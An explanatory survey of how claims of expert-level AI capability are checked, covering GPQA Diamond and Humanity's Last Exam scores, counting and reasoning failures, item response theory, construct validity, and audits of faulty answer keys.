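# Verifying Claims of Expert-Level AI Capability Against Simpler Reasoning Tasks

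## Expert-level exams and what a high score is taken to show

An expert-level claim is a statement that an AI model matches or beats trained specialists in some field. Such claims usually rest on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Each question is an item, and the answer key is the set of answers that the benchmark's makers count as correct. On the best-known benchmark of graduate-level science, the leading models now score far above people with doctorates in the subject, yet some of them miscount the objects in a picture.

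Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, ranks first on the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent company, with 95.45% correct on an exam of 198 science questions. But *CountVideoBench* (2026) tested the same model on counting objects of a certain kind in a video, using ten frames from each, and it gave the exact number only 26.9% of the time. Twenty volunteers who watched the same frames averaged 90.8%. The size of the gap is approximate because the volunteers had unlimited time and saw only 104 of the benchmark's 2,600 videos.

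Models also do worse than people on other counting tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 tie at 93.18% on the Vals AI leaderboard. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which consists of 85 visual puzzles, many of them counting tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. When the task was to count tangled loops, none of the six models tested solved a single puzzle, and the people solved them all. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), with only four to eight objects to count, people were right 95.5% of the time and a pool of six models, some of them much weaker than the leaders, was right 31.5% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models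 from several companies get it wrong.

Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness", meaning that a model succeeds on some very hard tasks but fails on some simple ones. Kelly and colleagues trace the phrase "jagged frontier" to work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in 2023 and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. The frontier is the limit of what a model can do, and it is jagged because it includes some specialist problems that people find hard but excludes some everyday ones that they find easy.

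How much jaggedness matters is debatable. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly fails a favourite question from GSM8K, an old set of school arithmetic problems. It adds that people fail the question too, that such lapses seem to be getting harder to find, and that they may have little practical importance because a model working on a larger task would often catch its own mistake. These are impressions about text, and the essay is less optimistic about images. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of flat-pack furniture, gave models the manual, and asked which step first used each part. The top models scored around 40%.

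### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, the "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark", in 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. "Google-proof" means that a clever non-expert should fail even with a search engine. One sample question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks how far apart their energies must be to tell the states apart. The solver has to know that a short-lived state has a spread of energies, use the uncertainty principle to estimate that spread, and choose the only option that exceeds it.

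To check how hard the questions were, the makers gave them to specialists in the relevant field and to skilled non-experts from other fields. The specialists got 65% right, while the non-experts got 34% even though they could use the web. Guessing randomly among the four options would yield 25%, so searching and general ability raised the non-experts' score about nine points above chance.

Figures like these are human baselines, the scores of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. The requirement that the items be the same is a problem here, because nearly all current scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Vals AI explains that a question entered Diamond if the expert validators had answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts had. Because this rule selects questions by how these people answered them, the experts will score higher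 on Diamond than on the full set, and the non-experts cannot score above one in three, or 33.3%.

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard from another independent testing company, nevertheless lists 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts beside the Diamond questions. Since 34% is above the ceiling set by the selection rule, these figures must describe the wider collection. The usual comparison of a model in the nineties with experts at 65% therefore mixes two sets of questions. A fair expert baseline for Diamond would need specialists who had no part in choosing its questions. insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) gives 69.7% for experts with doctorates, but the page is anonymous and is weak support for a precise number. The models are still more than 25 points ahead on either figure.

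The highest independently measured score on GPQA Diamond is 96.3%, recorded by Artificial Analysis for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which missed about seven of the 198 questions. The best score from another company's model, 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, is two questions lower. If one treats the 198 questions as a random sample from a larger pool of similar questions, the 95% margin of error on such a score is about 2.6 points either way, wide enough to cover the top ten places on the Vals AI board. Testers call such a benchmark saturated because it no longer separates the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped Diamond from its overall index on 4 September for this reason, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

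### Humanity's Last Exam

The second well-known exam, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), was created because models already exceeded 90% on MMLU, an older and easier test of general academic knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised the work. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. The exam has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of the Psalms are closed, according to recent scholarship on medieval Hebrew pronunciation.

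A filter sets this exam apart. Before a contributor could submit a question, several of the leading models of the time had to try it, and the question was rejected if they answered correctly. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, reports more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which produced a question that stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then refined these questions and selected the final set. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers fixed the number of questions at 2,500 in April 2025, after removing errors that the public reported and questions whose answers were easy to find on the web.

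The filter makes it hard to tell from the early scores how far the models were from human expertise. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1, scored 2.7% and 8.0% respectively. The organisers had removed the questions that such models could answer, which made low scores at launch almost certain, and they acknowledge that the low scores are partly a product of the design. Later scores are more informative because the later models were not used in the filter.

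Those scores rose fast. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in the organisers' own tests. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. That was only slightly early, as the record was 48.4% in February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had raised the record from 55.5% to 59.1% by 1 September. The newest independent top score is 61.4%, for Claude Opus 5.5, in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*.

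These figures are not directly comparable because test conditions that can change a score differ, such as the prompt, tools, output limit, grader, and reasoning effort. Reasoning effort is how much intermediate text a model may produce before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort, with a different Anthropic model taking over requests that triggered a safety filter. Artificial Analysis also uses only the exam's 2,158 text-only questions. About 14% of the full exam requires looking at an image, and a text-only score does not measure that ability, even though the counting failures involve images. For its current overall index, the company has switched to HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so scores on that index will not be comparable with 61.4% either.

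The human baseline is less well documented than GPQA's. Live Science reports that experts score around 90% in their own fields, but the organisers' article in *Nature* includes no human score in its main text. Without details of who was tested and under what conditions, the 90% is a weak baseline. No single person could sit the whole exam, so "expert level" here means the level of many specialists, each answering in one field.

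### From a score to an ability

Exams work for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve a graduate problem in quantum mechanics can almost certainly count mugs, so examiners don't need to check. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) disputes that the same inference holds for language models. Part of its argument is the philosophical claim that a model has only language, with nothing underneath, which is hard to settle. The practical part is easier to test. Developers tune their models to do well on leaderboards, much as a student crams for an exam, so a high score is a poor guide to how a model will do on other tasks.

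To get from "scored 96%" to "has expert-level ability", one has to assume six things. Researchers can test each of them.

1. The answer key is right. Where the key is wrong, a correct answer loses a point and a lucky error gains one. The problem is a real one, since *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found 16 wrong or physically impossible reference answers among 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Specialists can check a key by working through the items again.

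2. The questions were new to the model. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in what a model was trained on or can look up during the test. A contaminated score is partly a measure of memory. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam list models released after the exam in a separate group, because their builders had access to the questions, and they keep a private set in reserve. Testers can look for traces of the items in a model's training data or behaviour, or they can write new questions after its training has ended.

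3. The score carries over to similar questions. Nobody cares about these particular 198 items; they stand in for graduate science in general. In a perturbation test, researchers alter known items in a controlled way, for example by changing names or numbers, and compare the scores before and after. If the difficulty is the same and the score falls, some of the original success depended on details that should not matter.

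4. Simpler skills are intact. A graduate exam contains few direct checks of counting or careful reading, because its authors take these for granted. A targeted probe is a simple question built to expose one suspected weakness, as a counting picture does. Researchers can also use paired items, a hard and a simple question that call on the same skill, to see whether success on one goes with success on the other.

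5. Success is repeatable. The usual headline figure is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at an item is correct. A score of 96% fits a model that gets the same 190 questions right every time and always fails the other eight. It also fits a model that slips at random on one attempt in 25, whatever the question. A person who relies on the answers would want to know which of the two they have, and only repeated trials can tell them.

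6. The exam resembles the work. This is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. A chemist's job involves choosing problems, handling incomplete data and noticing when a result looks wrong, and very little of it arrives with four options. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam limit their own claim accordingly. In their view a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, and would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own. Comparing models with professionals on real tasks is the direct test.

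A faulty answer key or a contaminated test casts doubt on the score itself. If any of the other four assumptions fails, the score still holds but supports a narrower conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro's miscounting is no reason to doubt its physics answers, and no counting test in the literature refutes the claim that it answers closed graduate science questions better than most specialists. The miscounting does refute the broader claim that it has an expert's ability, because an expert who looked at the same frames would usually have counted correctly.

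## Why hard questions can be easier for a model than simple ones

Item response theory, the statistical theory behind tests such as the GRE, puts into a formula the assumption that people who solve hard items also solve easy ones. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a person answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and exp is the exponential function. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The remaining symbol, a, is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance climbs as ability rises past difficulty.

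With a = 1, the formula gives a solver of ability θ = 3 a 73% chance of answering a hard item (b = 2) correctly and a 99.3% chance on an easy one (b = −2), or about one miss in 150. If the solver does get 73% of the hard items but misses three easy ones out of ten, the formula puts the chance of an easy-item result that bad at about 1 in 29,000. Lowering θ to about −1.15 would make missing 30% of the easy items normal, but the solver should then get only 4% of the hard items. No single θ fits both results, so the score on the hard items doesn't predict the score on the easy ones.

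Statisticians look for such cases with a person-fit statistic, which flags answers that don't follow the order of difficulty. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied one to medical benchmarks, treating each model's answers on each topic as a separate test-taker. Most low-ability test-takers with three or more correct answers on very hard items (those that fewer than 20% of models got right) failed the fit test. Lucky guesses would produce the same pattern. Test-takers of medium and high ability fitted better, so a strong model's answers can mostly follow the order of difficulty when every item comes from a medical exam.

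Models can also have a consistent order of difficulty that differs from the human one. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted a simpler formula, with the same a for every item, to the answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. The resulting order also held for a family of models left out of the fitting. But human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, mostly correlated weakly with it. The highest correlation was 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between human and model difficulty on competition mathematics, and the two orders were reversed for some items. Translation can also change how difficult an item is for models. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), 21.0% of the MMLU items in Spanish and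 26.6% of those in Japanese differed significantly in difficulty from the English originals.

### Where the unevenness comes from

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) attributes many failures to the text models are trained on, their architecture, and the training objective of predicting the next word. Researchers have also proposed narrower causes, but the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

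One proposed explanation is that training data contain many exam-style problems but few of the questions that nobody bothers to write down. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compare a model that has seen three school arithmetic problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out the next problem step by step, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. They argue this without measuring it. Kordi and colleagues came closer to testing the proposal by giving further training to seven small open models, all released in 2024, using one tenth of a benchmark at a time, sorted by difficulty. The gains carried over best to neighbouring tenths and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was wide, the extra training sometimes made a model worse. This fits the proposal, since practice on hard items did not reliably improve performance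 on easy ones, but it doesn't show how today's leading models became uneven.

A second proposed cause is that models favor familiar text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word would do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The task's familiarity also mattered. GPT-4 could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made errors when multiplying the same number by 7/5 and adding 31.

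Those results are now old. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up on OpenAI's o1, found substantial improvement on many of the tasks but the same pattern in the remaining errors. A similar pattern may appear in newer work. In one experiment in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had to count a list of 11 items, and it answered 12 in 85% of cases. A bias toward familiar numbers would explain this, but so would other response biases.

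The evidence on salient cues is more recent and better controlled. In these questions, a prominent detail suggests an answer that an unstated condition rules out, as when a model is asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls the effect "salience bias", and *BrainBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40% on brainteasers where a physical condition reverses the usual answer. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on 19 scenarios, each written with a strong, medium and weak cue. Accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue.

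Li and colleagues also tested seven open models, for which they could read the exact probability of each answer. One scenario was a trip to a petrol station to fill the car's tank, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. In every model, the preference for driving grew with distance, along a curve much like the one for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is a real option. The need for the car shifted the curve toward driving but did not make the preference equally strong at every distance, as it would have if that need alone had determined the answer.

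A further experiment found that models also act on conditions that are absent. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes a condition. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the condition that the object is too heavy to carry. All ten models tested acted on an absent condition more often than they missed one that applied. They acted on absent conditions in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 18% of the time but never missed a condition that applied, so it would have received a perfect score on a test made up only of scenarios with the condition in place.

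The best-known explanation for simple failures is that models receive text in chunks called tokens instead of as letters. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), this is why models until recently could not count the r's in "strawberry". *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) supports this explanation with evidence that letter counts were meaningless when text was split in the ordinary way but became usable when the same kind of string was split differently.

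But tokenization can't fully explain counting errors. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of times a letter occurs in a text is the sum of its counts in the tokens, so a model could in principle learn the count for each token and add them up. If "strawberry" is split into "straw" and "berry", the number of r's is one plus two. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the word was split. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, random strings took about four times as many tokens as ordinary items, yet every model counted lists of them more accurately, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small models from 2024 were close to chance at counting letters. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly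 answered "1" whatever the word was, which looks more like a default answer than a failure to read the word.

Weak visual perception is the most likely cause of the counting failures in pictures and videos, but the case for it rests largely on ruling out other causes. A model that miscounts four mugs in a picture can handle the number four in text, so the error probably arises in what it extracts from the image. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *Embers of autoregression in the latest o1 model* gave a hint of this when it judged o1, a model built for reasoning, not much better than its predecessor GPT-4o at understanding images. That comparison is now dated. A cleaner test would give a model the same scene once as a picture and once as a written description. If it succeeded only with the description, the problem would be perception, and if it failed with both, the problem would be reasoning.

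### Gans's model of jagged intelligence

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, leaves the particular causes aside and works out what follows if a model has reliable answers at some points and has to fill in between them. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each has a number as its correct answer, and the answers vary along the line as a random walk, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not. At scattered points the AI model has the exact answer. Between two such points it draws a straight line from one answer to the next. Its expected squared error is then

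error = d₁d₂/(d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the nearest known point on either side. In the middle of a gap of length 2 the error is 0.5, in the middle of a gap of length 8 it is 2, and at a known point it is zero. How hard a person would find the task does not enter the formula. A graduate physics question can lie right beside a known point while a question about mugs falls in the middle of a gap.

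A user's task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. Gans compares the line to a bridge with one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long one, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. If the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a randomly chosen task is on average twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error is also twice as large. A benchmark with one question per gap would therefore make the AI model look twice as reliable as users find it.

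In this account, a larger AI model has more known points. Doubling their density halves the average error but shrinks every gap in proportion, so the unevenness relative to the average stays the same. This assumes the new points also fall at random. Developers who look for weak spots can do better. By Gans's formulas, a new support in the middle of the 8-metre span would cut the average error by 47%, compared with 3% for one in the middle of the 2-metre span. Both repairs would count equally on the benchmark with one question per span.

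Gans treats added reasoning as an extra piece of imperfect evidence about the answer. If that evidence alone has an error of n, the error after reasoning is

error after reasoning = error × n/(error + n)

With n = 1, reasoning reduces an error of 0.5 to 0.33, an error of 2 to 0.67, and an error of 20 to 0.95. Reasoning helps most where the model was worst, and no error can exceed n afterward, but some tasks remain riskier than others. If reasoning instead cut every error by the same proportion, the relative differences between tasks would not change. The value of n presumably differs between kinds of task. For instance, if the model misreads a picture at first, writing more text about it may add very little evidence.

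These results follow from assumptions rather than measurements. Nobody can observe the known points of a real system, real tasks don't lie on a line, and Gans chose the random walk because it keeps the algebra manageable. The model does show that steady progress on benchmarks and persistent odd failures can occur together, and that neither is evidence against the other.

### Construct validity

A test whose questions all lie near known points would measure something narrower than its name suggests. It would lack construct validity, an idea psychologists developed for traits that nobody can check directly, such as personality. They look for evidence such as whether the questions cover every important part of the ability, whether scores predict performance in real settings, and whether scores agree more with other tests of the same ability than with tests of different ones.

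In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well the makers of language-model benchmarks provide such evidence. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out the irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, a reviewer recorded the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the scoring method, and what the makers claimed based on the results.

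| Feature | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

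Of the definitions, 47.8% were for abilities whose meaning is contested. The reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them read, so small differences between the figures mean little. The review's coverage ends before Humanity's Last Exam appeared.

AIME, a mathematics exam that many benchmarks borrow from, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. That is sensible for people, whose arithmetic is not in doubt, but a language model could do well on the exam and still fail at arithmetic with larger numbers. McCoy and colleagues warned more generally in 2023 that tests designed for people tend to reveal the abilities models share with us and miss the weaknesses peculiar to models.

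Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as two benchmarks of the same ability did. A model that is better at one thing therefore tends to be better at others, but this does not show that ability lies on a single scale, because a correlation between rankings depends only on how models differ from each other. If all 53 had the same blind spot, it would not affect the rankings and could be found only by comparing the models with people.

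### What a simple failure shows

Some researchers take simple failures as evidence that language models match patterns without reasoning. A single failure is weak evidence for this, because everyone makes mistakes. The better argument compares performance on problems that have the same structure but differ in familiarity. The essay *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* finds this method in most studies on the question. In one of McCoy and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 decoded a sentence by shifting each letter back 13 places, the usual number on the internet, but produced a quite different sentence when the shift was 12. Someone who understands the rule can apply it with either number. According to this argument, if a model's success depends on familiarity, even its correct answers came from something other than the rule.

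One of the seven open models that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-120B, fits this argument. It usually chose correctly to drive on errands that needed the car, but its preference for driving grew with distance, as it did in the other models. It got the short trips right because it was unlikely to suggest walking anywhere. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on final answers alone, and should judge whether the intermediate steps are valid and actually lead to the answer.

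The main reply is that people are inconsistent in the same way, so if this inconsistency proved that a system cannot reason, it would prove the same about people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events. Both were highly accurate when asked what happens to soup on the stove after Ali turns the stove on (it gets warmer), but often wrong when the soup was on the table instead (it gets colder). People averaged only 71% overall, and the models tended to go wrong in the same places. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a question again, and even defended them, so carelessness does not explain the human errors. Psychologists have known for decades about such content effects, in which people who can solve a logical problem about one subject often fail an identical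 problem about another.

A second reply distinguishes competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. People who can state the rule for even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd number, and nobody concludes that they lack the rule. A model might likewise have an ability but make an error because of a question's wording or format. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right, so they looked inside the models. They found some artificial neurons that responded to a problem's abstract structure and others that responded to its particular content. When they altered the activity of these neurons, they found that the ones tied to content were mainly responsible for making the models' answers resemble human ones. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. This removes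 the contrast between the two, but it does not show that models reason by abstract rules.

But the comparison with people has limits. The model whose answers best matched the human ones was fairly weak, with 61% correct. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above the participants, and their answers were less like the human ones. Similar errors may also have different origins, since Song and colleagues point out that models pick up human biases from the text they learn from. And content effects don't excuse a model's failures on tasks where people hardly ever fail, such as counting tangled loops, which every human participant could do and no model could.

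The claim that a model has an ability it failed to show is most plausible when the model succeeds on a close variant of the question it missed, as GPT-4 did with the more common cipher. There is no such success with the loops, so anyone who thinks the ability is there would have to find a wording, format or amount of reasoning that produces correct answers.

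## Checking the test: answer keys, grading and test conditions

A model can also fail because the question is faulty. One item in Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 competition mathematics problems, asks for the perimeter of a figure when x = 3, but the benchmark doesn't include the figure. GPT-5 replied that the figure was missing and asked for it. The answer key gives 23, so the automatic grader marked this reply wrong. Another item asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem at a 2023 tournament. Nobody could work that out without the tournament papers, yet GPT-5 gave the number in the key and earned the point.

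Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) describe both cases in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. They had a mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 (14.6%), and marked 247 (5.6%) as impossible to solve from the text or to grade against a fixed answer. Of those 247, 115 ask for a proof, and the key may say only that the statement is proven.

GPT-5 gave the only sensible reply to the perimeter question, one of the easiest in the collection, but the result would suggest that it can't do school geometry. A faulty simple test can make a model look weak, and a faulty expert exam can make it look strong, so both need the same checks.

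### Wrong keys in Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its own agents on it. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse then used one of those agents and independent specialists to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers (±3.7 points) and supported about half. The verdict on the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

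In response, the exam's organisers, Phan and colleagues, estimated that experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health questions and on 15.4% of the whole public set. The 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the difference between the two audits therefore depends on how much disagreement is required to call an answer wrong. Neither audit proves the disputed answers wrong, because dissenting experts and published papers can also be mistaken. But *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found a similar rate of faulty answers in physics.

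Quick reviewing partly explains the wrong answers. The organisers told reviewers they did not have to verify a full solution if this would take more than five minutes, and checking a graduate-level solution can easily take longer. FutureHouse has since released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

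The exam's filter, which kept only questions that the leading models failed, probably did more damage. A question with a wrong key nearly always passes, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that contributors had the wrong answer in 5% (an invented figure) of their roughly 70,000 attempts. Nearly all of those 3,500 faulty questions would pass, making up about 27% of the roughly 13,000 that passed in total. Expert review came afterwards, but the filter itself can turn a low error rate into a high one. The effect grows as models improve. If better models had let only 7,000 questions through, half of those would have been faulty.

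The same effect can occur in collections of simple questions. Someone who gathers easy questions that models get wrong will also gather some with wrong answer keys, such as a question whose writer miscounted the objects in a picture. A human baseline guards against this. If most people who haven't seen the key give the official answer to an easy question, the key is probably right.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists judged whether each question was clear and complete and whether its official answer was correct. Several AI models also made eight attempts at each question, to test whether any could reproduce the official answer. In-house experts then made the decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. When a question looked faulty but repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections,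 and a final reviewer chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, for example because experts could not agree or because the reviewers lacked the knowledge to check them.

Only 27% of the exam passed without changes, but the share of wrong answers may be lower than 73%, because more than half of the 19 kinds of defect that Zhai and colleagues list concern the worked solution, which is not used in scoring. The change in scores is a better guide to how many questions had errors that affected scoring. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the verified exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up about a quarter of the exam.

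The gain warrants some caution because Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and because AI models took part in the checking. If the experts leaned toward the models' answers, the corrected exam would favour models. Using two separate teams reduces this risk. Specialists who had not seen any model's answers could measure any such bias by checking a sample of the corrections.

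If 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong, a solver who gives the true answer to every question will score only 84.6%. The same limit applies to people, so Live Science's figure of around 90% for human experts is hard to accept unless the keys in their fields were better than average or the experts shared the question writers' mistakes. The best model, at 61.4%, is still far below the limit. For now, the errors in this exam mostly make models look weaker than they are.

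### The highest honest score on GPQA Diamond

On GPQA Diamond, the leading models score close to the ceiling or above it. David Rein, the benchmark's lead author, explained how to estimate that ceiling in an NYU blog post. Two experts tried each question in the full collection, and they chose the official answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the other cases, the expert later described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%, so up to 26% of the questions could be faulty.

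Diamond should be considerably better, because a question was included only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had clearly made a mistake. But an expert can pick the right option for a wrong reason. Rein therefore estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's questions are sound, and guesses that experts rarely pick the right option this way.

LabIndex, an online catalogue of benchmarks, lists the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. If two experts tried each question, then on about 37% of the questions one expert must have been wrong, leaving only one independent expert who supports the answer key. The 81.3% is a better baseline for models than the usual 65%, though it comes from the same experts who helped select the questions.

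LabIndex also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the Diamond questions may be invalid, though another LabIndex page gives the estimate as 5% to 10%. At 8%, 16 of the 198 questions would be invalid and 182 sound. A model that answered all the sound ones correctly and guessed on the rest would get about four more right, for a total of 186, or 94%. The 96.3% that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra amounts to about 191 correct answers. To reach that score, the model must have matched the answer key on at least nine of the 16 invalid questions, which pure guessing would do less than once in a hundred tries.

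One possible explanation is that fewer questions are invalid. If 5% are invalid, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 96%, which fits the score. Rein suggests another explanation, that a question with a mistake can still have a predictable answer. A GPQA question on quantum computing misuses a technical term and contains a wrong formula, but physicists could still find the official answer, one of them by eliminating the other options. Rein argues that above the ceiling, models improve mainly by getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. A model may also have seen the answers, and auditing the answer key can't rule that out. In any case, a rise from 94% to 96% on this test is very weak evidence of more scientific knowledge.

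### Finding suspect keys from the models' answers

Checking by hand is expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000 to make, with experts earning nearly $100 an hour. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the answers of many models to decide which items deserve a specialist's time. They add two numbers to the usual item response formula:

P(correct) = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

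As before, θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. The new terms are c, the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and d, the chance that a very strong one does. On a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often and d falls toward 0. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flag the item if the second curve fits the answers better. One suspect item they show is a question about business etiquette in Japan, where the official best answer is that women should take the lead in meetings.

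They applied the method to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Of the 200 most suspect items, 95% had wrong keys. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. A much simpler rule, which ranks items by how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, was correct for 91.5% of its top 200, which is good enough for a quick check. Easy benchmarks had errors too, and some errors in GSM8K's arithmetic problems reappeared in newer benchmarks that reuse those problems.

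To decide which keys were wrong, Land and Bikel relied on GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models. This weakens the percentages, because strong models supplied both the evidence against a key and the final decision on it. For GPQA, whose questions are hard to judge without expertise, Land and Bikel assumed that every key was right, so their study gives no error rate for that exam.

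The method could also flag a good simple question as a bad one. If strong models suggested walking to the car wash more often than weak ones did, the correct key ("drive") would look wrong. Land and Bikel acknowledge that a low d can mean that an item is too hard for even the best models. A flag is a reason for people to review an item, but deleting flagged items automatically would remove some of the questions that best expose a weakness.

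FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult original mathematics problems, shows how much an early spot check can miss. After mathematicians rechecked a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, after human review. It fixes 135 problems and drops 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

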